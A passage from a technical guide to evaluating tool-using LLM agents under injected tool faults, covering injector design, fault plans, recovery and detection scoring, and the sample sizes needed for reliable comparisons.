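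*AgentAbstain* (2026) notes that few tool-use benchmarks systematically reward stopping. It cites an earlier benchmark, ToolBeHonest, on which frontier models scored only 37 to 45 out of 100 at recognising unsolvable tasks. ToolBeHonest shows the model a set of tools and asks whether the task is solvable before the model calls any of them. With injected faults, a controller can discover that the task is impossible only by calling the tools, so its calls should count towards the grade.

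For the invoice, the grader could require that the controller received a failure from both tools, left the invoice unchanged, and named the failed step without giving a euro price. One attempt per tool is enough after a message such as "tool permanently removed", but the controller should retry at least once after a timeout.

In C1 tasks with persistent faults, ToolMaze scores whether the controller stops instead of calling later tools that depend on the broken one. In one published example, a model recognised that a date was corrupt, called the next tool anyway, and failed. The standard prompt requires the controller to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention stopping. When it was replaced by a prompt with an instruction to halt and report if no approach works, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a large model, on C1 tasks with explicit persistent faults rose from 9 to 60 percent. A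 tester who wants to measure judgement rather than obedience should therefore tell the controller that it may stop.

To detect quitting too early, the test also needs solvable tasks that begin the same way as the impossible ones. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) does this for question answering with a search tool. In some runs, every result is useless. In others, the first one, two or three results are useless before the search recovers, and in a third group the failures begin only at the third result. Combining these runs with clean ones ensures that neither always quitting nor never quitting is right. The late failures also help distinguish a controller that responds to bad results from one that quits after a fixed number of steps.

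The tester should then report how often the controller stops on impossible tasks and how often it stops on solvable ones. Subtracting the second rate from the first gives a single score that a controller can't raise by stopping on every task. A controller that stops on 80 percent of the impossible tasks and 10 percent of the solvable ones scores 70 points, while one that always stops or never stops scores zero. If a quarter of the tasks were impossible, a controller that always stops would get 25 percent on a plain average without solving any of them.

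This depends on labelling the tasks correctly. Zhu and colleagues design every C2 task to have an alternative path, yet in their home-automation example, a C2 task with a persistent silent fault, the run they call successful ends with the controller halting. If the alternative path was still open, they counted giving up too early as a success.

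## Building the fault injector

The *injector* is the program that sits between the controller and its tools and replaces chosen results with faulty ones. It can be short, because every tool call already passes through the harness at a single point. It is harder to determine afterwards which faults reached the controller and what happened to the services behind the tools.

### From chaos engineering to tool calls

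*ChaosLLM* (Iannillo, 2025) injects faults at the line of code where the harness runs a tool, whereas chaos engineering usually disrupts virtual machines, containers or network links. A decorator (a function that wraps another function) intercepts the call, so neither the controller nor the tools need any changes. The decorator can refuse the call, delay it, let it hang forever or return a wrong answer. The wrong answer can come from a "delta" fault, which shifts a number slightly or edits a single character, or an "incorrect" fault, which returns obvious nonsense of the right type.

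A text file lists the experiments, one per line, and each run starts in a fresh process with a fixed seed. Iannillo ran five small tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill, on GPT-4, a smaller model derived from it, and o3. OpenAI has not published the size of any of these models. The models answered correctly in 37 of the 45 runs where tools returned nonsense, but in only 20 of the 45 where tools returned slightly wrong results. All the faults were persistent, so the experiment couldn't show whether retrying helps.

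Fifteen of the 45 runs with hanging tools ended with a correct answer, but in all fifteen the model did the work itself and never called the hanging tool. These runs are not evidence of recovery, because the fault never happened. A real hang also tests the harness more than the controller, since the model can't react until the harness times out. Chen and colleagues avoid this by returning the text of a timeout message.

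A decorator has to fit the framework that runs the controller. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, a later study by Iannillo and colleagues, uses a proxy instead. The controller connects to the proxy as if it were a tool server, and the proxy forwards calls to the real server. The proxy works with any framework that supports the Model Context Protocol. For local Python tools like those in BFCL, a wrapper function is enough.

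### The wrapper

The pseudocode below adapts the algorithm of Chen and colleagues, with a log, an explicit copy and a counter reset added.

```text
at the start of a task:
    blocked = tools that the scenario disables for the whole task
    faults_left = 5
    streak[tool] = 0 for every tool

when the controller calls tool(args):
    if tool is in blocked:
        log "blocked"
        return the blocked-tool message       # the tool does not run

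    fault = none
    if faults_left > 0 and streak[tool] < 2:
        fault = random draw for this tool     # "none" with probability 0.60

    if fault is none:
        streak[tool] = 0
        return run tool(args)

    faults_left = faults_left - 1
    streak[tool] = streak[tool] + 1
    log the fault
    if fault is explicit:
        return the error message              # the tool does not run

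    result = run tool(args)
    return corrupt(copy of result, fault)     # only the copy changes
```

The injector checks for blocked tools before the random draw, so an impossible task stays impossible. Blocked calls don't count towards the limit of five faults.

The copy in the last line is needed because a Python tool may return the database's own record rather than a duplicate. If the injector changed $269.16 to $236.86 in that record, it would change the keyboard's actual price. The exchange tool would then calculate a refund of $35.47, as the controller had stated, and the altered price would no longer be an error.

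*ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a similar wrapper, which either returns an error message without running the tool or runs the tool and modifies the response. It has no blocked tools or limits, and it chooses between the two branches based on whether the fault is "recoverable", which conflates visibility with persistence. The injector should store these two properties separately, because a visible fault such as a 403 error can last for the whole task, and a silent one such as a wrong price can disappear on the next call.

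When this wrapper injects an explicit fault, it doesn't run the tool, so the state stays unchanged. This keeps the error message true and makes a retry safe. If the injector instead ran the exchange and then returned "HTTP 403 Forbidden", which means the shop refused the request, the controller could reasonably tell the customer that nothing had been exchanged. But the order would have changed, and the grader would score the controller on a change that the error message implied had not happened.

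Silent faults are riskier when the tool changes something. The tool has already run, so a controller that rejects the result and repeats the call performs the action twice. A tester checking only whether the controller detects wrong values should corrupt the results of lookups, not those of exchanges or payments.

The injector also needs a rule for calls that would have failed anyway. In an environment described below, from *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), the service returns its real error and the injector saves the planned fault for the next matching call. Otherwise, a controller that makes a mistake in its first request would use up the fault without encountering it.

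### When a timed-out call has already succeeded

To imitate an exchange that goes through although the tool reports a timeout, the wrapper needs one more branch, which runs the tool, discards the result and returns the timeout message. The four possibilities are then:

| Case | What happens in the service | What the controller reads |
|---|---|---|
| Clean call | The action takes effect | The true result |
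| Explicit fault | Nothing | An error message |
| Silent fault | The action takes effect | An altered result |
| Lost reply | The action takes effect | A timeout message |

A lost reply looks identical to an ordinary timeout, so the controller has to look up the record before it retries.

To test this, Li, at Microsoft, built LIMBO, an environment with six simulated services for jobs such as billing, email and software deployment. Each timeout comes in several versions with identical text. In one, the service never ran the request. In another, it ran the request but the reply got lost. In a third, the request is still on its way and takes effect 90 seconds later.

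Li tested nine models of undisclosed size. When the reply was lost, six frontier models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they nearly always checked whether it had gone through before retrying. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4-mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated it in 18 percent. When the request was still on its way, the frontier models' rate rose to 56 percent, because the check found nothing and they sent the request again. That version therefore tests the design of the service more than the controller's judgement. Small models have not been through this test, but the gap between the stronger and weaker models is a good reason to include the lost reply when testing small ones.

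A test should include both the lost reply and the ordinary timeout, because a controller that never retries would pass only the first, and one that always retries would pass only the second. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) applies the same principle to single decisions. It replays each retry decision in every hidden situation that fits what the controller has seen, and counts both duplicated and missing actions.

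Checking only the final state can miss a duplicate action. If a controller charges a customer twice and then refunds one payment, the final balance is still correct. Li's grader therefore reads a ledger of every action that took effect. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) likewise keeps the record of effects separate from the harness's own log, because a crash can leave the log incomplete. Xu replayed saved model responses, so the experiment tests harnesses rather than controllers. In 200 crash and replay trials, simple harnesses repeated the action 117 times, and one with full safeguards never did.

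The tester also has to know how the tool handles repeated requests. Many payment services accept an *idempotency key*, a label they use to recognise and ignore retries. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent, the action, its content and a rounded timestamp. The harness should compute such a key once and reuse it for retries, because recomputing it later may change the timestamp, and the service would then treat the retry as a new request.

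The keyboard shop has no such keys, but it allows only one exchange per order. If a controller repeats a successful exchange without checking whether it worked, it gets "Error: non-delivered order cannot be exchanged". The repeated call does no damage, but the controller may then tell the customer that the exchange failed. Testing for duplicates requires an action that the service will perform twice, such as sending an email or charging a card.

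### Random draws and fixed plans

The wrapper above draws its faults at random. This produces combinations that a tester might not think of, such as a timeout followed by a wrong price from the same tool, and requires no information about the individual tasks. But two controllers will receive different faults, so a difference between their scores may be due to chance.

A fixed plan gives every controller the same test. In *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026), each task file contains a fault plan along with the instruction, the tools and the conditions for success. A fault can start when the controller calls a certain tool, makes its *n*th call or uses certain arguments, or it can start with a given probability under a stored seed. A plan for the keyboard exchange could look like this:

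```json
{"task": "keyboard_exchange", "seed": 17, "faults": [
  {"tool": "get_product_details", "on_call": 1, "fault": "timeout"},
  {"tool": "get_product_details", "on_call": 2, "fault": "wrong_price",
   "old": 269.16, "new": 236.86}
]}
```

Sigdel and Baral generated 6,800 tasks this way, covering database records, document retrieval, files and scheduling. They apply every fault before the tool runs, so the benchmark includes timeouts, rate limits, authorisation failures and renamed fields but no plausible wrong values. Another fault type rewrites error messages to make them misleading.

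Their results also show that a replayable test can fail to separate good controllers from bad ones. They ran three rule-based programs, with no language model, on 1,000 test tasks, and each solved 25 percent. Two could repair a failed call, which raised the recovery rate on timeout tasks from 0 to 50 percent, but the success rate on those tasks stayed at 50 percent. Half of the timeout tasks evidently didn't require recovery. None of the programs solved any task with a rate limit or an authorisation failure. Before finalising a plan, a tester should write one scripted solution that recovers and one that doesn't, and keep the task only if the first passes and the second fails.

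The same seed can produce different faults for different controllers. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, the faults depend on the seed and on the sequence of calls so far. If the injector takes each draw from one stream of random numbers, an extra lookup at the start shifts every later draw by one place. The injector can avoid this by computing each draw from the seed, the task, the tool and the number of times the controller has called that tool. The second product lookup in a task then gets the same draw for every controller, although the limits on faults can still cause differences.

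The calculation of each fault's seed must not include the controller's name. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) shares its seeds across the methods it compares, but it also uses the method as an input to each fault's seed. As described, two methods could meet different faults on the same task, which would defeat the purpose of sharing the seeds.

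Replaying a fault also doesn't guarantee that the controller will behave the same way. Kraishan ran models through a provider that doesn't let users set a seed for text generation, and two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 percent of the time. Each fixed plan therefore still needs several runs.

With fixed plans, a team can end up tuning its prompts during development to one timeout on one particular call. A reasonable compromise is to generate plans at random, save them, and use one set for development and a fresh set for the final comparison.

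### How many faults, and how close together

Three settings control the random version. Chen and colleagues set the probability that a call is clean to 0.60, the maximum number of faults per task to five, and the maximum number of consecutive faults on one tool to two.

If each call is clean with probability *p*, a task with *n* calls meets no fault at all with probability *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *p*ⁿ. For a task with seven calls:

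| Probability of a clean call | Tasks that meet no fault (%) | Average number of faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.80 | 21 | 1.4 |
| 0.90 | 48 | 0.7 |
| 0.95 | 70 | 0.35 |

The averages don't account for the two limits, which would lower them slightly. The limits don't affect the middle column, because they only matter once a fault has occurred.

At 0.60, each call has a 0.40 chance of a fault, so almost every task meets at least one and most meet several. Chen and colleagues describe this as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real failure rates, and their 4-billion-parameter model passed more than twice as many tasks at 0.95. The severe setting produces many faults per run but makes failures hard to explain. Silent faults account for 0.14 of the 0.40, so about 65 percent of seven-call tasks meet at least one, but only about one in seven of those tasks is free of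 explicit faults. If a controller fails one of the others, the silent fault may not be the cause. Kraishan injects a single fault per run, which makes the cause much clearer but doesn't show how faults combine.

At the same probability per call, longer tasks are more likely to include a fault. If each call has a 0.95 probability of being fault-free, a task with 20 calls has a 64 percent chance of at least one fault, compared with 30 percent for a task with seven. To compare short and long tasks, a tester can adjust the probability to the length. For half of the tasks to include a fault, it should be about 0.91 for seven calls and 0.97 for 20.

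The limit of five faults per task makes the end of a long task easier than the beginning. At 0.60, a controller uses up the five faults after about 12 or 13 calls on average, and from then on every unblocked tool works perfectly.

The limit on consecutive faults is also the maximum number of retries a controller needs, so with a limit of two, the second retry always works. Silent faults count too, so a timeout followed by a wrong price reaches that limit. The next call would return the right price, but a controller that accepts the wrong one has no reason to make another call.

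### Making sure the fault reaches the controller

A fault tests nothing if the controller never calls the affected tool. Kraishan attached missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults to tools in the reference solution, which the controller was likely to call. Even so, missing-tool faults fired in only 71 percent of the runs and renamed-parameter faults in only 74 percent. Timeouts and corrupted values could affect any tool, and they fired in 99 and 97 percent of the runs, respectively.

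Kraishan reports these rates and leaves out runs in which no fault fired. This is sensible, but it can bias a comparison with clean runs. A controller that never calls the chosen tool may already have gone wrong. Leaving out such runs removes some failures from the faulty condition but not from the clean one. A fairer comparison would use only clean runs in which the controller called the same tool.

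Including runs in which no fault fired understates the damage that faults do. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* tested models of 20 and 120 billion parameters. With the injector on, 12.2 percent of runs met no fault, and in about half of those the model made no tool call. The average task score fell by 60 percent across all runs with the injector on, and by 67 percent when the fault-free runs were excluded.

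Controllers that make more calls encounter more faults. In the same study, runs averaged 8.6 faults under one of the three agent frameworks, and 2.3 and 1.8 under the other two. Persistent wrong values made up 12.5 percent of the planned faults but 28.9 percent of those that occurred, because controllers kept calling a tool that seemed to work. A tester should therefore report the faults that occurred along with the planned settings.

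A fault's timing affects how many calls the controller has left to recover. Kraishan ends each run after 15 tool calls, so a fault on call 13 leaves two calls to recover and finish the task. Most of Kraishan's faults came early. The injection rule set the wait at half the number of user messages in the task but measured it in tool calls, so in a typical task of five messages, a fault could occur from the second call onwards. The median fault came on the third call, in tasks whose reference solutions take about seven. A tester can place faults in the middle of a task by basing the wait on the number of calls in the reference solution, and can leave room for recovery by raising the call limit by the number of extra calls it requires.

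For silent faults, the later results matter as much as the remaining calls. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way, even though a later tool result contradicted the false value in only one of them. In the keyboard shop, the contradiction appears during the exchange, when the tool returns −3.17. If the customer only asks for the price and leaves, no result contradicts the false value. The log should record the first contradictory result, if there is one, to distinguish runs where the model missed a contradiction from runs where there was none.

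### Tests to run before the first model

A bug in the injector produces results that look like the controller's behaviour. Kraishan runs a self-test on every task before collecting any data. The table extends those checks to cover the likely bugs.

| Check | How to run it | A bug it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Clean mode never faults | Run a scripted solution with and without the injector and compare every result | The wrapper changes the format of results |
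| Each fault fires as planned | Script the calls and compare the log with the plan | A fault fires twice, too early or never |
| Corruption keeps the type and changes the value | Corrupt real results from every tool | A quantity of 1, raised by 10 percent, rounds back to 1 |
| The state stays consistent | Compare the database after a fault with the state that the plan predicts | The injector alters the database's own record |
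| A replay gives the same fault | Run the same plan twice with the same calls | The draw depends on the time or on other runs |

Empty results contain nothing to alter, so Kraishan's injector returns placeholder text instead. This breaks the rule about types, but it happened in only 2 of 374 runs. Skipping the fault and waiting for the next call would be cleaner.

Scripted calls can't show whether the injector affects a real model, so a tester should also run the controller through an injector that changes nothing. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* did this and found no significant difference in scores after correcting for multiple comparisons. It could not rule out a slight effect in one of the six combinations of framework and model.

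The second check should cover frequency as well as position. That study calculated its intermittent fault rates for a tool that alternates between working and broken phases, but its injector used the rates differently. As a result, only 6 of the 1,905 faults that fired were intermittent, instead of the planned 8 percent. Drawing 10,000 faults without running a model and counting them takes seconds and would have revealed the mismatch.

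The log needs enough detail to identify each fault. In Xu's original trials, one fault type could either drop a reply or delay it, and the records didn't show which had happened. Xu had to add the missing records and run a supplementary experiment. Each log entry should record the fault, the call, whether the tool ran, the true result, and the result the controller received. The entry must not appear in the text that the controller reads.

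For faults that hide what the service did, Li wrote 31 tests based on scripted controllers with known weaknesses. One controller always retries, so it should duplicate an action only when the original request takes effect. Another checks the service's state before retrying, so it should fail only when the request is still on its way. Li then checked that real models couldn't use the message they received to tell an ordinary timeout from a lost reply. Their first action after the message was the same in 87 percent of matched pairs, about as often as in two runs of the same situation (82 percent).

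## Scoring detection, recovery and cost

Kraishan scores the stages of handling a fault separately because a success rate doesn't distinguish between failures that need different fixes. A controller that accepts a wrong price needs a reason to doubt plausible numbers, while one that detects the error but can't find the right price needs better planning or more tools. Anyone with a good injector log can score the stages the same way.

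### Four outcomes from one log

The injector's log, the controller's messages and the end state are enough to compute four outcomes:

| Outcome | Rule | In the keyboard shop |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The controller describes the result as a problem, repeats the call, or consults another source before using the value | It looks up the $236.86 keyboard again before promising a refund |
| Changing course | The first call after the fault uses a different tool or different arguments | It searches by name after the lookup by number fails |
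| Recovering | The run reaches the goal, or stops correctly if the goal is out of reach | The exchange goes through and the customer hears $3.17 |
| Extra calls | Calls in the faulty run minus the average in clean runs of the same task | Nine calls instead of seven |

A cautious controller may repeat calls out of habit, so the rule for noticing has to run on clean runs too.

The rate of changing course is only meaningful alongside the correct response for each fault. After a timeout, the right reaction is usually to repeat the identical call, which scores as no change, so a higher rate isn't always better.

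Kraishan also counts runs in which the controller calls the same tool three or more times in a row after the fault. This happened in 12.5 to 22.2 percent of runs, depending on the fault. Only 0.8 to 1.8 percent of runs had three calls in a row with the same arguments, which suggests that few controllers were stuck in loops. Some of the repetition may be ordinary work, such as looking up three products, but Kraishan gives no figure for clean runs to compare against.

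The faults added a modest number of calls, averaging about half a call for a timeout or a corrupted value, 1.5 for a missing tool and 1.9 for a renamed parameter. These averages miss some of the extra calls because runs were limited to 15 calls. Between 25 and 32 percent of faulty runs reached that limit, compared with 23 percent of clean ones, and how many more calls they would have taken is unknown. The average should therefore be reported with the share of runs that hit the limit.

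### ToolMaze's three formulas

Zhu and colleagues use three scores for ToolMaze, their benchmark of tasks with planned recovery routes:

```text
task success rate  = successful runs / all runs

recovery rate      = runs that met the fault and recovered
                     / runs that met the fault

cost of one run    = 1 - (c* / max(c, c*)) * success

recovery cost      = sum of costs over runs that met the fault
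                     / all runs
```

Here *c* is the number of tool calls from the first faulty result to the end of the run, *c\** is the smallest number that would have been enough, and *success* is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the minimum is 4 calls and the controller takes 8, a successful run has a cost score of 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A failed run has a cost score of 1 regardless of the number of calls.

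The recovery rate (PRR in the paper) counts a run if the controller retried a transient fault, took another path, or correctly gave up on an unsolvable task, even if the rest of the task goes wrong. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a model with 397 billion parameters, recovered from 28.4 percent of the explicit persistent faults it met, but succeeded in only 18.8 percent of the runs with such a fault. The success rate alone would understate how well this model recovers from a broken tool.

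The recovery cost is harder to use. Its sum covers only the runs where the fault occurred, but the printed formula divides by all runs, so runs without the fault count as having zero cost. Suppose two controllers always succeed but take twice the minimum number of calls whenever the fault occurs. If it occurs in 90 of the first controller's 100 runs and 60 of the second's, their recovery costs are 0.45 and 0.30. The second controller may score lower only because it more often went wrong before reaching the faulty tool. Dividing by the number of runs where the fault occurred fixes this, giving both controllers a recovery cost of 0.50.

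Even then, the score combines failures and extra calls in one number. A controller that recovers with no extra calls in half of its runs and fails in the other half scores 0.5, and so does one that always recovers but makes twice the minimum number of calls. Most people would much prefer the second. The formula is also undefined when the right reaction is to stop at once, because *c* and *c\** are then both zero. It is simpler to report the recovery rate and, separately, the extra calls in runs that recovered.

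Zhu and colleagues rank models by the average of task success, recovery rate and one minus recovery cost. Success counts twice in this average, once directly and once through recovery cost, so the ranking reflects efficiency less than it appears to.

### The controller's own clean run as a yardstick

If a controller can't finish a task with working tools, its failure with faulty ones doesn't show what effect the fault had. Kraishan therefore compares each faulty run with a clean run of the same model on the same task. State agreement is the share of public fields in the environment that have the same value at the end of both runs. A faulty run counts as recovered if all these fields match.

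Two clean runs agree only 63.3 percent of the time, so that is the baseline for this score, rather than 100 percent. After a timeout, 59.6 percent of runs matched the clean run, a drop of less than four points that is within ordinary variation. Of the four faults Kraishan tested, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9 percent.

The baseline differs greatly between models. Claude Haiku 4.5's clean runs without its reasoning mode agreed with each other 84.4 percent of the time, compared with 41.7 percent for three of the six models. (The paper does not list the models' sizes.) A fault has much less room to lower a score of 41.7 percent, so a small drop for an inconsistent model doesn't show that it handles faults well. Each model needs its own baseline, drawn from more than two clean runs per task, since two runs give only one pair to compare.

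A controller can match its clean run and still be wrong. If it orders the wrong keyboard in both the clean and faulty runs, it counts as having recovered, and if it orders the right one only in the faulty run, it counts as having failed. Like any check of the end state, this comparison also misses errors that don't change that state, such as a wrong price that the controller only repeats to the customer.

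If a benchmark has a trustworthy grader, it is better to compare the pass rates with and without faults. This subtracts out the controller's ordinary failures and doesn't reward consistent mistakes. The clean-run method is more useful for a company's own tools, where nobody has written reference solutions.

Testing only the tasks that the controller passed in a clean run doesn't justify blaming the fault for every later failure. If the controller has a 60 percent chance of passing each task on any attempt, it will fail about 40 percent of those tasks on the next attempt even without a fault.

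### Deciding whether the controller noticed

Rules about repeated calls identify some detections, but a controller can also notice a fault and mention it without repeating the call. Kraishan used a second language model, a *judge*, to read these messages. The judge receives one tool call, its result and what the controller wrote next, but no information about whether the injector altered the result.

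At first the judge chose between three labels: no reaction, acknowledgement, and noticing a problem but explaining it away. Kraishan labelled a random sample of 100 runs by hand, without seeing the judge's labels, and the agreement was poor. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47. Merging the labels into yes or no raised it to 0.69. On the 92 runs that both had labelled, they agreed 85.9 percent of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 55 percent agreement, so they achieved 31 of the 45 percentage points available above chance.

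That is good enough to compare large groups of runs but not to trust a single label. Judge errors also make controllers look more alike. Suppose a judge is right 90 percent of the time, both when the controller noticed the fault and when it didn't. True detection rates of 80 and 40 percent would then be measured as 74 and 42 percent, shrinking the gap from 40 points to 32.

The validation sample had too few runs with corrupted values, the case in which it is hardest to judge whether the model noticed the fault. Only about 20 of the 92 randomly chosen runs would contain one. Kraishan was the only human coder, so we don't know how often two people would have agreed. A better sample would contain, say, 50 runs for each type of fault and 50 clean ones, with two people labelling all of them.

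The judge also labelled clean runs, to measure how often controllers reported nonexistent problems. They did so in 26.8 percent of the 306 clean runs in which the chosen call had succeeded. This false-alarm rate has to accompany every detection rate. A controller that flags 80 percent of faulty results and 50 percent of good ones is worse at telling them apart than one that flags 60 percent of faulty results and 10 percent of good ones.

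Kraishan rightly left out clean runs in which the chosen call returned one of the environment's own errors, such as a failed login. Controllers acknowledged those errors 90 percent of the time, as they should. The comparison is still slightly uneven, because the judge looked at the middle call of each clean run, whereas half of the faults occurred by the third call. Comparing each fault with a clean call to the same tool at the same point in the task would be fairer.

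### Repeats, rewording and faults together

In *ReliabilityBench*, Aayush Gupta runs each task several times, rewords the request, and injects faults into the tools. The single score *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*) is the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed when the rewording has strength *ε* and the faults have strength *λ*. It extends pass^k, the measure from τ-bench, to include rewording and faults.

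At *ε* = 0.1, the request is reworded with synonyms, different date formats or a different order of conditions. At 0.2, it may also contain irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. The reworded request must lead to the same end state, so the original grader works unchanged. At *λ* = 0.2, the injector is set to disturb 17.5 percent of calls with a mixture of timeouts, rate limits, partial responses, schema drift and stale data.

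The experiment covered 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, whose sizes are undisclosed, in two agent designs. ReAct alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model writes down what went wrong and tries again. With two runs per setting and a separate test of individual faults, this came to 1,280 runs. That sounds like plenty, but each comparison uses only a small part of them:

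| Comparison | Pass rates (%) | Difference in runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original and strongly reworded requests (Gemini) | 96.9 and 88.1 | 14 of 160 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini, strongly reworded | 88.8 and 88.1 | 1 of 160 |
| ReAct and Reflexion, original requests (Gemini) | 97.5 and 96.3 | 1 of 80 |
| ReAct and Reflexion, strongly reworded (Gemini) | 90.0 and 86.3 | 3 of 80 |
| Mixed faults and rate limits only | 96.3 and 93.8 | 2 of 80 |

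Only the effect of rewording is large enough to take seriously, and even that comes from 20 tasks. Gupta concludes that rate limits are the most harmful fault and that simpler agents cope better with stress. The first conclusion depends on two runs. The best evidence for the second is that ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 explicit faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. Even if every fault were an independent trial, the 95 percent interval for ReAct's advantage would run from about −4 to +31 percentage points. Reflexion may well be worse under faults, but this experiment can't establish it. The cost comparison is much firmer. GPT-4o cost about 80 times as much as Gemini for nearly the same pass rate.

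*ReliabilityBench* claims that single-run scores overstate reliability by 20 to 40 percent, and advises readers to expect an agent that scores 90 percent on a benchmark to reach 70 to 80 percent in production. Its data don't support numbers that large. The biggest drop it reports is from 96.9 to 84.0 percent, under rewording and faults combined. Both figures are supposed to be shares of 40 pairs of runs, but no whole number of pairs out of 40 gives either percentage.

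The general point about single runs is sound, and *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of planning and optimisation tasks, shows it more clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large model, attempted 32 easy tasks three times each, with an average pass rate of 39.6 percent. It solved 18 tasks at least once but only 7 every time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have solved about 25 at least once and about 2 every time. Its successes therefore cluster in certain tasks, which strongly affects how many runs a test needs.

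### Does recovery follow a law?

Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, claim that a simple formula predicts how much a controller loses to faults, which they call Expected Recovery Regret (ERR). ERR is the controller's expected total loss minus that of the best possible way of recovering. In these totals, the loss at step *t* is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ, with *γ* = 0.9, so later steps count for less.

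Nobody knows the best possible way of recovering, so the formula uses an Efficiency Score (ES) that a tester can compute from a log. A failed run scores 0. A successful run scores 1/(1 + 0.5*C*), where *C* is its cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and ES is the average over all runs. The proposed law is

ERR ≈ (1 − ES) / (1 − *γ*) = 10 × (1 − ES).

A controller with an ES of 0.814 should therefore have a regret of 1.86, and Vuddanti and Chittiprolu report 1.87. They tested five recovery methods, including their own, FORTIFY, with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The formula's predictions were off by about 2 percent on average, with no fitted constants. When they made costs more variable, the formula broke down roughly where their derivation implied it would. These results would be impressive evidence if regret had been measured independently of ES.

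The derivation gives reason to doubt that it was. It assumes expected loss is proportional to 1 − ES. Summing a constant loss of 1 − ES over infinitely many discounted steps gives exactly 10 × (1 − ES), so the law largely restates its own assumption. The derivation also contains an unknown constant for how strongly cost affects loss. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu absorb this constant into the scale of the score instead of measuring it, so the theory doesn't determine the size of the predicted regret.

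A comparison in the revised version of the paper shows how much this matters. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu replaced ES with a cruder score, the success rate minus 0.5*C*, and the average error rose from 1.9 to 15.2 percent. They take this as evidence that only ES has the right form. But the cruder score is too high by nearly the same factor every time. The last column multiplies its predictions by 0.85:

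| Recovery method | Reported regret | Law with ES | Cruder score | Cruder score × 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.17 | 6.88 | 8.42 | 7.16 |
| ToolBench | 5.02 | 4.96 | 6.05 | 5.14 |
| ToolReflect | 4.31 | 4.23 | 5.12 | 4.35 |
| CRITIC | 3.45 | 3.39 | 4.04 | 3.43 |
| FORTIFY | 1.87 | 1.86 | 2.16 | 1.84 |

With that one constant, the cruder score's average error falls to about 1.2 percent. Once each formula has a free scale, their fits to the data are too close to distinguish.

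Other details are worrying too. The best recovery behaviour in the experiments is supposed to approximate the optimal policy, so the best method should have a regret near zero, not 1.87. The test across four benchmarks covers hardly any range of ES, which lies between 0.813 and 0.816 in all of them. In the first version of the paper, the *observed* regrets in one table are identical to the *predicted* regrets in another for four of the five methods, and nearly identical for the fifth. That version also gives only a predicted regret for its one small model, Llama 3 8B.

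This evidence shows that the law fits existing results, but not that it can predict new ones. A test of prediction would fix the scale on one set of faults, then use the law to predict a loss for new faults and new controllers. That loss would have to be measured independently of ES, such as the money a shop loses through wrong orders. ES is still a usable summary of success and cost, as long as the success rate appears beside it.

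### How many runs a comparison needs

The same controller's score varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding tasks and found that a score based on one run per task shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Scores still varied at temperature zero, where the model's word choice is least random. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) attributes about 54 percent of the variance in its agents' scores to differences between runs of the same configuration.

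Suppose a tester wants to detect a fall in the pass rate from 60 to 50 percent. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For independent runs, the number needed in each condition is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two pass rates. This gives about 390 clean runs and 390 faulty ones. A fall to 55 percent takes about 1,530 runs per condition, and a fall to 40 percent takes fewer than 100.

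Runs of the same task are not independent, because a model tends to pass an easy task every time and fail a hard one. With *m* runs per task, the required number of runs grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how similar runs of one task are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing with 13 repeats per task, found factors between 2.4 and 12.4, and at 12.4 the 13 runs give little more information than one.

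Kraishan's baseline of 63.3 percent comes from 384 clean runs on 24 tasks. Its interval, which allows for runs sharing tasks, is 53 to 73 percent, about as wide as 88 independent runs would give. Treating all 384 runs as independent would narrow it to about 58 to 68 percent. To compute an interval that allows for shared tasks, a tester can draw 24 tasks at random from the 24, with repeats allowed, keep all the runs of each drawn task, and recompute the score. After a few thousand draws, the interval is the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a direct formula for such intervals and reports that ignoring such grouping can make the standard error three times too small.

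Shared tasks become an advantage when both conditions use them. The tester subtracts each task's faulty pass rate from its clean pass rate and analyses the differences, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Repeats then reduce only the noise within each task. The table shows what this means for the fall from 60 to 50 percent, assuming that *ρ* is 0.3 and that the fault's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 15 points:

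| Runs per task in each condition | Tasks needed | Total runs per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 287 | 287 |
| 5 | 72 | 360 |
| 20 | 32 | 640 |

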